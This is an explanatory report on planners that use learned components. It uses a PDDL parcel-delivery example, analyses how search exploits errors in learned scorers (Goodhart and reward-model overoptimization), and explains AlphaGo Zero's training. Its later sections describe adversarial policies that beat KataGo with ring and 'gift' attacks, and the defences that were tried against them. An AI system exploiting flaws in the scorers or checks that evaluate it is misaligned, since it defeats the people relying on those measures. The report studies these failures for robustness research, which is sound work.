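# Planners that learn and learning systems that plan: how each improves the other, and what can go wrong

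## How planners and learned models work, and where a learned part can enter a planner

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out a sequence of actions in advance. A planner is a program that searches for such a sequence, given a description of the start, the goal and the available actions. A machine learning system instead adjusts its internal numbers to fit examples or experience, then produces answers for new cases.

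A planner's output can come with a guarantee because another program can check the plan step by step against the problem description. But someone has to write that description, and the search slows down badly as problems grow. Learned models can work from raw data and are usually fast once trained, but they are sometimes wrong without any sign of it. Researchers have combined the two for more than sixty years. Whether a combination keeps the planner's guarantee depends mostly on what the learned part does inside the planner.

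### A truck, a parcel and a closed bridge

A truck and a parcel stand at a depot, and the parcel has to get to a village. The short road leads from the depot to a riverside stop and then over a bridge, which is closed. The long road passes a farm and a mill. To keep the example small, both roads are one-way, towards the village.

A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment: the truck is at the depot, the parcel is at the depot, and so on. An action changes some of these facts. The goal is a condition on the final state, and a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to a state where the goal holds. The standard language for writing all this down is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL description has two parts, a domain for the actions and a problem for the start and the goal, so that many problems can share one domain, as Núñez-Molina, Mesejo and Fernández-Olivares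 (2023), in *A Review of Symbolic, Subsymbolic and Hybrid Methods for Sequential Decision Making*, explain. Here is the drive action, followed by the problem:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (road ?from ?to) (open ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?t ?to) (not (at ?t ?from))))

(:init (at truck1 depot) (at parcel1 depot)
       (road depot riverside) (open depot riverside)
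       (road riverside village)       ; the bridge: no "open" fact
       (road depot farm)   (open depot farm)
       (road farm mill)    (open farm mill)
       (road mill village) (open mill village))
(:goal (at parcel1 village))
```

Two more actions, load and unload, move the parcel into and out of a truck at the same place. The bridge is closed because the file contains no `open` fact for it. PDDL follows the closed-world assumption, under which any fact missing from the state is false.

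Chen, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *AI Planning*, give the rule for applying an action in set notation. An action *a* is applicable in a state *s* if all its preconditions are in *s*. The next state is (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*), which means the old facts minus those the action deletes, plus those it adds. For example, driving truck1 from the depot to the farm deletes `(at truck1 depot)`, adds `(at truck1 farm)` and leaves every other fact the same.

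With five places, the truck can be in five positions and the parcel in six (the sixth is inside the truck). That gives 30 combinations, and a person can solve the problem at a glance. Three trucks and ten parcels on the same map give about 134 billion. Planners therefore search selectively, usually with heuristic search. A heuristic is a function that estimates how far a state is from the goal, and the search looks first at states with lower estimates.

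A simple heuristic for the delivery is the number of actions still needed if the bridge were open. At the start this gives 4 (load, drive, drive, unload), while the true number is 5. The A* algorithm ranks each state by *f* = *g* + *h*. Here *g* is the number of actions taken so far, and *h* is the heuristic's estimate of the number remaining. After loading, the two useful options are the riverside stop, which scores 2 + 2 = 4, and the farm, which scores 2 + 3 = 5, so A* tries the riverside first. The only applicable action there is to unload the parcel onto the bank, which scores 3 + 3 = 6. A* therefore turns to the farm, then the mill, then the village, each at *f* = 5, and returns the five-action plan over the long road. It explored one unnecessary state, the riverside, because the heuristic treated the bridge as open.

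Planners can build heuristics of this kind on their own by solving an easier version of the problem. Chen and colleagues describe the best-known version, the delete relaxation, which removes the deleting effects of every action. In the relaxed delivery problem, after two drives the truck would be at the depot, the farm and the mill at once. This is impossible in the real world, but the relaxation still gives quite good estimates.

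A planner is sound if it never accepts an invalid plan, judged by its own description of the problem. It is complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists, and optimal if the plan it returns has the lowest possible cost. A* is optimal when its heuristic is admissible, that is, when it never overestimates the remaining cost. The open-bridge heuristic is admissible because opening a road never makes the shortest route longer. Greedy best-first search drops *g* and follows *h* alone, so it often finds a plan sooner but doesn't guarantee the lowest cost. Many practical planners also give up that guarantee for speed. Núñez-Molina and colleagues distinguish optimal planners from satisficing ones, which balance plan quality against planning time, and from agile ones, which ignore cost and look for any valid plan as fast as possible.

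In this report, a checker is an ordinary program, with no learned parts, that tests whether a finished plan is sound. It starts from the initial state, tests each action's preconditions in turn, applies the action's effects, and tests the goal at the end. This takes little computation because the number of steps to test is the length of the plan, however long the search took.

### What a learning system adds

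A plan covers one start state, whereas a policy is a function that proposes the next action in any state. If somebody took the parcel off the truck at the mill, the next step of the five-action plan would still be to drive the truck on without it. A policy would propose loading the parcel again.

Reinforcement learning is the main way to get a policy without a description of the actions. The learner tries an action, observes the next state and a number called the reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Chen and colleagues list five levels of access a learner can have to its environment. They range from an agent that gets a single life in an unknown world, through agents that can restart or query a simulator, to a program that can look up the exact probability of every outcome. At the fifth level, which is the planner's, the same exact information comes in a structured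 form such as PDDL.

A value function estimates how well things will turn out from a given state. The exact value function for a policy π satisfies the Bellman equation, which in a deterministic world reduces to V(*s*) = R(*s*, π(*s*)) + V(*s*′), where R is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next state, and V = 0 at the goal. Suppose every action costs one unit, so that its reward is −1. Under the policy that takes the long road, the value is −1 when the parcel is in the truck at the village, −2 at the mill, and −5 at the start. The value under the best policy is the negative of the true remaining cost, which is what a heuristic estimates, so a search can use a learned value function as a heuristic by flipping its sign.

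The last learned part is the world model, a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. It has the same role as the PDDL domain, but it contains millions of fitted numbers instead of readable preconditions. It will also predict what happens when a truck drives onto a closed bridge, even if its training data contained no such case.

Work on combining search and learning is nearly as old as the field. In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM described a checkers program that tuned its own evaluation function, the formula its search used to score board positions. In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published STRIPS, the ancestor of PDDL's action format. A year later, with Peter Hart, they extended it to store successful plans in generalised form as macro-actions, sequences that the planner could reuse as single steps. Richard Sutton's Dyna (1991) combined learning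 an action model with planning in it. PDDL arrived in 1998, and the planning competitions built up a large stock of shared test problems. By the 2000s several groups were learning rules and features from small solved problems to speed up larger ones, and from about 2018 much of this work used neural networks that take graphs as input. Chen, Trevizan and Thiébaux report in *Tutorial on Learning for Planning* that learning rose from the seventh most common topic at ICAPS, the field's main conference, in 2019 to the third by 2024. ICAPS's *Workshop on Bridging the Gap Between AI Planning and (Reinforcement) Learning (PRL)* began in 2020 and reached its tenth edition in 2026. ICAPS's *Workshop Program Overview* for 2026 also lists separate workshops on language models and on reliability.

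### Five positions for a learned part

ICAPS's *Workshop on Reliability In Planning and Learning (RIPL; joint with HSRL)* roughly sorts learned parts into planning models, action decisions and search guidance. Sorting them by the consequences of an error gives five slightly finer categories. A learned part can order the search, prune it, supply the action model, write the goal, or accept the finished plan. The delivery problem is small enough to illustrate one error in each position.

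Suppose first that a learned heuristic orders the search, and that its training examples date from when the bridge was open. It estimates that every riverside state is close to the goal and every state on the long road is far from it. The planner therefore searches all the riverside states, none of which leads to the goal, before it tries the long road. This example has only three riverside states, but a real road map might have three million. The plan is still valid, because the heuristic doesn't determine which actions are applicable. A bad estimate can also make the plan longer than necessary. If the bridge were open and the heuristic overestimated the distance from the riverside, A* could return the five-action plan when four actions would do.

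Pruning is riskier than using a learned heuristic, though the code may look much the same. A learned filter removes places and actions that it classes as irrelevant before the search begins. A filter trained on the old deliveries, which all crossed the bridge, removes the farm and the mill, leaving only a depot, a riverside stop, the closed bridge and a village. The planner searches all of these and reports that no plan exists. With the heuristic, a badly ranked state stays in the queue, so the planner eventually reaches it. The planner can never reach a pruned state, so combining it with the filter makes the search incomplete.

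An error in the action model is worse, because it can make the planner return a plan that fails when carried out. Suppose a program has learned the drive action from logs that recorded the truck's position and the road map but not closures, so the learned action has no `open` precondition. The planner returns load, drive to the riverside, drive to the village, unload. This plan is valid and even optimal under the learned model. In the world, the truck stops at the closed bridge on the third action and is stuck there because the road is one-way.

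Now suppose a language model, a neural network trained to continue text, translates a dispatcher's request into PDDL. The request is "send the truck to the village with the parcel", but the model writes the goal as `(at truck1 village)`, which omits the parcel. The planner solves this goal correctly. Its plan is three drives over the long road, without loading the parcel, because loading would add an action the goal doesn't require. The truck therefore arrives empty.

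The fifth position is at the end, where a learned verifier, a trained model, scores a finished plan and decides whether to accept it. People use one when no exact description of the problem exists or when writing one would take too much work. A learned verifier can accept an invalid plan. For example, if another program proposes the invalid four-action plan over the bridge, the verifier can give it a high score and accept it because it resembles thousands of good deliveries.

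| Position of the learned part | What comes out | What an exact checker does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the search | A valid plan, late or longer than necessary | Passes it, correctly |
| Prunes the search | "No plan exists" | Has nothing to check |
| Supplies the action model | A plan that fails at the bridge | Rejects it only if the checker has the correct model |
| Writes the goal | A valid plan that leaves the parcel behind | Passes it |
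| Accepts the finished plan | An invalid plan | Would reject it, if somebody ran the checker |

The verifier's mistake is the easiest to repair, at least where a correct PDDL file exists, because the checker can be run as well. A checker can't detect the false "no plan" because it tests one plan at a time, and "no plan" is a claim about all of them. Running the search again without the filter would expose the error, but it would take the time the filter was meant to save. The mistakes in the action model and the goal are in the description itself, so a checker that uses the same file as the planner accepts both the plan over the bridge and the plan with the empty truck. With an independent and correct action model, it would catch the bridge error. To catch the missing parcel, it would need an independent statement of what the dispatcher wanted, but if that were available, there would be little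 reason to have a language model write the goal.

People make this kind of mistake too. If someone writes `?t - object` instead of `?t - truck` in the drive action, its first parameter can be anything, because `object` is PDDL's type for everything. The optimal plan is then for the parcel to drive itself to the village in three actions. A checker accepts that plan as well, because soundness is always relative to a description. Proof checkers have the same limit, since they test every step of a proof but not whether the theorem is the one somebody had in mind.

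A learned policy's place in this scheme depends on how it is used. It orders the search if it decides which actions the search tries first, and it prunes the search if the search only ever considers its top few suggestions. When a policy acts alone, there is no finished plan to check, so safety has to come from outside the policy, for instance from a shield, a monitor that blocks unsafe actions as they come up.

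### Why search magnifies errors in a score

The planner was bound to run into the bridge error. The best plan under the faulty model is the one that relies on the error, so an optimal planner always returns it. If the missing closure had been on a third, longer road, nobody would have noticed. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) calls this planner overfitting, meaning behaviour optimised to exploit errors in the model. The effect has older names in other fields. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) traces it through the winner's curse, post-decision surprise (1984) and the optimizer's curse (2006).

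Ordinary noise is enough to cause this effect, even without a flagrant fault like a missing bridge closure. In the following example, each candidate plan has a true value X, drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). A learned model gives each plan a score of X + Z, where the error Z is an independent standard normal number. The scorer is unbiased because the expected error is zero for a plan picked at random. The planner, however, picks the plan with the highest score.

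The scores have variance 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is √2 ≈ 1.41. The expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws is exactly the integral of *n* · *x* · Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ · φ(*x*) over all *x*, where φ is the normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general version. Chen and Tyler (1999) approximate the expected maximum as Φ⁻¹(0.5264^(1/*n*)), which is about 2.49 for 100 draws and 3.83 for 10,000. Multiplying by √2 gives the expected score of the winning plan, about 3.5 for 100 candidates and 5.4 for 10,000.

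On average, half of the winner's score is true value and half is error, because the two have the same distribution and are added with equal weight. The winner's expected true value is therefore about 1.8 for 100 candidates and 2.7 for 10,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the general rule for normal variables in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. When both means are zero, the expected true value is the score times Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)), where X is the true value and Z is the error. If the error had a standard deviation of 3, the true value's share would fall to a tenth, and the best of 100 candidates would score about 7.9 with an expected true value of about 0.8.

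In the example, true value still rises with more search, from 1.8 to 2.7, so searching harder is worthwhile as long as it takes little compute. But the score becomes a worse forecast, because the expected overestimate also grows from 1.8 to 2.7. Anyone who knows the variances can correct for this by halving every score, but that leaves the ranking unchanged, so the planner still picks the same plan. A correction improves the choice only when some scores are noisier than others, so that the noisy ones shrink more. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of the problem to beat, using Bayesian estimates, but adds that computing them is often infeasible.

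The effect of the overestimate again depends on where the learned part sits in the planner. In a heuristic, it sends the search to an overrated state where there is nothing to find, so the search takes longer. If the learned score decides which plan to execute, no later step corrects the error.

All of this assumes that errors have light tails, so very large errors are extremely rare. Many real distributions have heavy tails, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose a candidate plan scores 10. If value and error are both normally distributed, the most likely explanation is a value near 5 and an error near 5, because one draw of 10 is far less probable than two draws of 5. If the error is heavy-tailed, the most likely explanation is an ordinary plan with an error of about 10, and the harder the planner searches, the more likely it is to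 find such a plan.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two results about keeping only candidates whose score exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If true value and the error in the score are independent, the error is heavy-tailed and the value's tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected true value of the remaining candidates falls back to the average of all candidates. If instead the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential and true value has no upper bound, the expected true value grows without limit.

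They also ran a simulation similar to the worked example. They took the best of N candidates for N from 1 to 65,536, with 100 trials each, and set the standard deviation of true value to twice that of the error whenever the error's was finite. With normal errors, true value rose steadily with N. They then tried three heavy-tailed error distributions, each with two distributions of true value. In five of these six cases, true value rose at first, peaked at around 100 to 1,000 candidates, then declined. In the sixth, it peaked much later. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose variance is infinite, search never produced a worthwhile gain in true value. Gains over the first hundred candidates therefore don't show that more search will help, and searching the next ten thousand can reverse them.

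Learned scorers may not have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source reward models, networks that score a language model's answers, and found score distributions broadly consistent with light tails. They are more doubtful of the other assumption, that error and true value are independent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) lends this doubt some support by constructing cases in which the error depends on the true value. In one of them, the true value falls to its minimum as the score rises to its maximum, and it falls faster when the tails are lighter. Light tails are therefore not enough to rule out this failure without some knowledge of how the errors arise.

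*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) gives another bound, which needs neither assumption. It treats selection as shifting weight from all N candidates onto a few. Choosing the top *k* moves the weights by a distance of √(N/*k* − 1), and the true gain can differ from the gain in score by at most this distance times the standard deviation of the errors across the candidates. For the single best of 100, that is almost 10 standard deviations. The bound is tight because all the error could be in the one plan the planner picks. The maximum of normally distributed scores grows more slowly than this bound, only in proportion to the square root of log N. The guaranteed gain from picking the top plan therefore gets worse as the number of candidates increases, even when the average gain does not.

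Their experiments suggest that something like the bad case does occur in planning. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to open a drawer. The planner started from a policy copied from demonstrations, tried 256 random variations of its next moves at every step, and favoured those that a learned scorer rated highest. The scorer was trained on a person's judgements of which of two video clips showed the better attempt. On its own, the copied policy opened the drawer in all 10 runs, with an average return of 898. Hard search on the scorer trained from 300 such comparisons opened it in none of 20 runs, with a return of 216. The same search reached 1,090 when it used the true reward instead of the scorer, so the search procedure itself was fine.

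The standard test did not reveal the problem. That scorer agreed with the human labels on 97% of the comparisons held back from training. Another drawer scorer, trained on 500 synthetic labels, reached 88% on the same kind of test, but its scores for the planner's own candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns. Held-out accuracy measures the scorer on typical data, while search leads the planner to untypical candidates. Labeling the planner's own attempts helped most. Using half of the 500 labels this way raised the return under hard search from 504 to 834. On a window-opening task, however, search against the learned scorer improved on the no-search result at every number of labels tested. These results come from simulated tasks with small networks and mostly ten runs per setting.

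Evidence from other planners is mixed too. *CriticJEPA* (2026) reports that additional optimisation inside a learned world model mainly improved the model's own score and improved the executed outcome much less. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners on learned models and found that all of them were optimistic, by nearly the same amount at any given planning horizon (between 2.05 and 2.19 units of return at the shortest). The gradient-based optimiser alone was the least optimistic planner at the shortest horizon and the most optimistic at the two longer ones. A hybrid of that optimiser and random sampling showed no sign of exploiting the model more than sampling did. The comparison varied the kind of search more than the amount, so it does not contradict the worked example. It also does not settle whether gradient-based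 search is especially likely to find a model's errors.

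## Go programs that learn from their own search

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. Programmers can write these rules down exactly, so a Go program starts with a correct action model, and scoring a finished game is simple. But Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and a search from the middle of a game almost never reaches the end, so the program has to stop partway and estimate who is winning.

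AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, was the first to learn that estimate well enough to beat top players. It defeated the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in 2016. AlphaGo first learned from the games of human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, which had only the rules and its own games. A year later, AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi as well. The strong open-source Go programs that followed copy this training loop.

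### How the search chooses where to look

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, *p*, and a value, *v*, between −1 (the player to move will lose) and +1 (the player to move will win). In the terms of the delivery example, *p* is a policy and *v* is a value function.

The search algorithm is Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree of positions and adds one position at a time, in a step called a simulation or a visit. For every move *a* from every position *s* in the tree, the program stores the network's probability P(*s*, *a*), the number of visits so far N(*s*, *a*), and the average value Q(*s*, *a*) of the positions those visits reached. A simulation starts at the current position and, at each step, follows the move with the highest total of

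Q(*s*, *a*) + *c* · P(*s*, *a*) · √(Σ N(*s*, *b*)) / (1 + N(*s*, *a*))

where the sum runs over all moves *b* from that position, and *c* is a constant that sets how much the search explores. This formula is called PUCT. Its first part favours moves that have turned out well. The second part favours moves that the network rates as likely but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as the visits to a move add up.

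Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has made 100 visits to three possible moves, so that the square root is 10.

| Move | P | N | Q | Exploration part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 79 | 0.10 | 0.6 × 10 / 80 = 0.075 | 0.175 |
| B | 0.3 | 19 | 0.05 | 0.3 × 10 / 20 = 0.150 | 0.200 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | −0.20 | 0.1 × 10 / 3 = 0.333 | 0.133 |

The next simulation follows move B, even though A has the better average. It then applies the same formula at each turn, including the opponent's, until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet. The network evaluates this position once. The program then adds the position to the tree and updates the average of every move on the path with its value, switching the sign at the opponent's turns. If the new value is −0.35 from the first player's side, B's average drops from 0.05 to 0.03 and its total to 0.174, so the next simulation goes to A.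 If the new value is +0.45 instead, B's average rises to 0.07 and the next simulation follows B again.

During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds, and then chose a move based on how often the simulations had visited each option. Visit counts are steadier than average evaluations, because one overly high evaluation can inflate the average of a move with few visits.

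### Training the network on the search

The visit counts also serve as training data. The program converts them into search probabilities π, with each move's π proportional to N^(1/τ). The temperature τ is 1 for the first 30 moves of a game, which keeps the games varied, and close to zero afterwards, so that the program always plays the most visited move. If the search in the example had stopped after its 100 visits, π at temperature 1 would be 0.79, 0.19 and 0.02, compared with the network's own probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Training pushes the network's probabilities towards π, which here means giving more weight to A.

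When the game ends, the rules determine the result *z*, which is +1 if the player to move in that position went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + λ‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the winner, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the third, with a very small λ, discourages large parameters. If the network gave the example position a value of 0.2 and the player won, the first term would be (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second would be 0.68, and its minimum is 0.58, when *p* equals π.

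The best network so far generates 25,000 games against itself in each round, and training draws positions from the latest 500,000 games. Every 1,000 training steps, a new version of the network plays 400 games against the current best and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them. A better network strengthens the search, which provides better training targets for the next network. To keep the program from always favoring the same moves, DeepMind mixed random noise, weighted at one quarter, into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search.

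The search computes the target π from the network's own values, except where it reaches the end of a game, whereas the target *z* comes from the rules. If the network's values are wrong about some kind of position, π can be wrong in the same way, and only the results of actual games can correct the error.

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) gave the general scheme its usual name, expert iteration. A slow expert, here the tree search, works out good moves, and a fast apprentice, the network, learns to imitate them. The improved apprentice then guides the expert's next round of search. The paper's title alludes to Daniel Kahneman's book on fast, intuitive and slow, deliberate thinking. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, draws the same parallel with human thinking but adds that nobody knows how similar the human and artificial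 processes are. The loop needs both imitation and improved search. Silver and colleagues mention an earlier system for Atari games that trained a network on the output of tree search but never used that network to improve the search, so there was no second round.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program gets one result at the end of a game and has to work out which of several hundred moves led to it. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, an interview with an engineer who rebuilt AlphaGo, points out that with expert iteration, the search suggests an improvement at every move. AlphaProof, a theorem prover discussed in a later section, gets the same advantage outside games by using expert iteration with a proof checker in place of the rules of Go.

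AlphaGo Zero still needed the rules of Go to work out the result of each move in its search. MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, replaced the rules inside the search with a learned model. One part of its network turns the board into a list of numbers, a second predicts how a move changes that list and what reward follows, and a third predicts move probabilities and a value from the list. Training only requires these predictions to match the search's visit counts, the rewards and the outcomes, so the list doesn't have to resemble a board. MuZero reached AlphaZero's level in Go, chess and shogi, and it also learned Atari games, for which no written action model was available. A mistake in the learned model can lead to a bad move but not to an illegal one, because the real game accepts only legal moves. Robots have no similar safeguard, which is one reason why planning with neural world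 models, the subject of a later section, is harder in robotics.

### What the search and the training each contribute

Silver and colleagues measured the benefit of search by having the finished network play without it, always choosing the move with the highest probability. It reached an Elo rating of 3,055, on a scale where a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of their games. With five seconds of search per move, the same network reached 5,185. By comparison, the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol was rated at 3,739.

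The lower figure is also evidence that the network had learned a good deal from the search. Without looking ahead, it came within 89 points of the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which searched using 176 graphics processors.

Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version, trained for 40 days, won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm but started from human games and had handcrafted features. These comparisons show that human examples are unnecessary, but they don't isolate the value of the search targets, because the human-trained network learned from different games as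 well as different targets. A cleaner test would train two networks on the same self-play games, one with the visit counts as targets and one without.

AlphaGo Zero was surprisingly late to learn ladders, a detail that looks more important now than it did in 2017. A ladder is a zigzag capture that can run across the whole board. Human beginners learn it in their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero learned it long after it had picked up much subtler ideas. So the training loop doesn't learn things in the same order as humans, and the program may still have lacked some easy ones when training ended.

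### A ring of stones that beat KataGo

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program, written mainly by David Wu and first published in 2019. It uses the AlphaZero loop with many improvements. Self-play might make such a program hard to exploit, because any weakness would give its opponent, an identical copy, a way to win. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this by training a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo.

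The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim, and learned only from its own moves. It could run the victim's network on any position but had no access to the network's parameters. Its tree search used the victim's network to predict the victim's replies, since the aim was to exploit this particular opponent. The adversary began with random parameters and would have lost every game against the full KataGo, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions and moved it to stronger ones as it improved. Later they also increased how much the victim could search.

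When KataGo played without search, the first adversary won 99.9% of games by getting it to pass and end the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the outcome, and this adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

They repeated the training against the patched program and found a much more serious weakness. The new adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones. It surrounds the ring from outside, fills the remaining empty points next to it, and captures the entire ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates KataGo's chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when nothing can save the ring.

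This adversary won all 1,048 games when the patched KataGo played without search. With 4,096 visits per move, far more than it needs to beat the best humans, unpatched KataGo still lost 97% of 1,000 games. The adversary isn't a strong Go player in any ordinary sense, because human amateurs beat it. Giving it more than 600 visits per move didn't improve its results. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo's network, which is a lot for an attack but far less than building a stronger program would normally take. Wang and colleagues also cite Timbers and colleagues, who trained a similar attacker against a private copy of AlphaZero and won 65% of games when AlphaZero used 800 visits per move.

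Without further training, the ring adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the adversary had learned move sequences suited to KataGo and was using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies. People, who can adapt the idea to each opponent, did far better. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones, an advantage that would let a human professional beat almost anyone. Other players have since used the method against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

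KataGo is harder to beat by ordinary means. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026, but he had a two-stone advantage and said afterwards that he couldn't be confident of winning consistently.

### Why deeper search left the fault in place

More search helped KataGo, but very slowly. When Wang and colleagues gave it a million visits per move, the adversary still won 82% of 50 games. At ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary won 72%. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists positions in which KataGo missed the correct move even after a billion visits.

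Tree search cancels most random error by averaging the network's values over many positions. If each value were too high or too low by 0.5, independently of the others, the average over 10,000 positions would be off by only about 0.005. But when the network misjudges a doomed ring as safe, it makes the same mistake in nearly every position that contains the ring. If it evaluates 10,000 of these positions at +0.95, the average is also +0.95, though the true value may be −1.

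To find the error, the search has to follow the attack until the capture is close enough for the network to get the value right. With PUCT, this takes many visits. While every move has about the same average value, only the exploration part of the formula differs between moves, so the search divides its visits in proportion to the network's probabilities. Suppose the network gives each move of the capturing sequence a probability of one tenth. One visit in ten then follows the first move, and one in a hundred follows the first two. A search of 4,096 visits gets between three and four moves into the sequence, and ten million visits get seven moves in. Each further move takes ten times as many visits, so the search may not find the capture until it is too late to save the ring. Real positions are less regular, and some obvious replies have much higher probabilities, but this exponential growth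 is why a search 2,400 times as large can make so little difference.

KataGo's search stops before it has played out every line, so its choice of move depends on the network's value estimates for unfinished positions. With unlimited visits, the network would affect only the order of the search, which would eventually find the right move, and a fault in the value function would only slow it down. In a real search, such a fault also loses games. An opponent who has learned where the values are wrong will deliberately steer towards those positions, which is worse than the selection effect in a planner that runs into its own errors by itself.

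The training loop had little chance to correct the fault by itself. Large rings almost never came up in KataGo's self-play. When one did, both players used the same network, so the side that could have captured it had no reason to try. The game result *z* was the only exact signal in the loop, but the network could learn from it only about captures that a player carried out.

### Attempts at a repair

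If missing examples caused the fault, adding them should help. Since December 2022, a small share of KataGo's self-play training games, at first 0.08%, have started from hand-written positions with rings on the board. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the newest network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated networks, and it learned to win again with a slightly different ring.

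In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of defence and two others. They attacked KataGo's newer networks, which had more than twice as much of the corrective training. They also ran a longer contest in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. Lastly, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Wu had suggested that convolution caused the weakness, since a network that works locally might not detect that a long chain of stones closes into a ring.

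The table gives the adversaries' win rates from both papers. Wang and colleagues tested the networks from 2022 and May 2023, and Tseng and colleagues tested the rest.

| Program under attack | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| | | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring attack, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
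| | | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| | New adversary, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| | | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence worked against the attacks that the program had trained on. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the earlier adversaries. But each new adversary found another ring, larger or smaller or with different stones inside it. A human player would see these as the same trick and could stop one as easily as another. The network seems to have learned the particular rings it met and not the general idea. New attacks also took little computation, with the separately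 trained adversary using less than 5% of what had gone into the nine-round program.

The nine rounds helped: the separate adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo searched eight times as much. More search did not protect the undefended KataGo of 2022 in this way. An attacker with more computing power might still do better, but making attacks require more computation is an improvement, even if it doesn't solve the problem. The main obstacle to going further was the adversary's computation, which was 18 times KataGo's. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding ways to generate varied attacks with less computation, or training against a population of different opponents.

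In the table's gift attack, which doesn't involve rings, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could recapture, but the recapture is illegal because it would repeat an earlier board position. The consequences follow within two or three moves, and more search by KataGo weakened this attack faster than the ring attacks. That fits the earlier calculation, in which a little extra search corrects an error only if the consequences are a few moves away.

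The transformer lost 78% of the time, so convolution can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likelier cause, because a program that plays only itself has little reason to explore strategies that neither side uses. But in a 2025 conference paper, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues trained networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play, and the purely convolutional network was still highly vulnerable when tested on recorded ring attacks. Human games rarely contain such rings either, so the shortage of examples may matter more than self-play itself.

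Their own design alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games that Wang and colleagues supplied, it cut what they call the attack probability from 70% to 24%. It also recognised ladders correctly 80% of the time, up from 59%, so the architecture seems to help with patterns that span the board. But the games came from an adversary that had trained against KataGo and couldn't adapt to the new network. The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the vision transformer at 512 visits, which is a far better result for the defence than 24%. Retraining the adversary was still enough to defeat the vision transformer.

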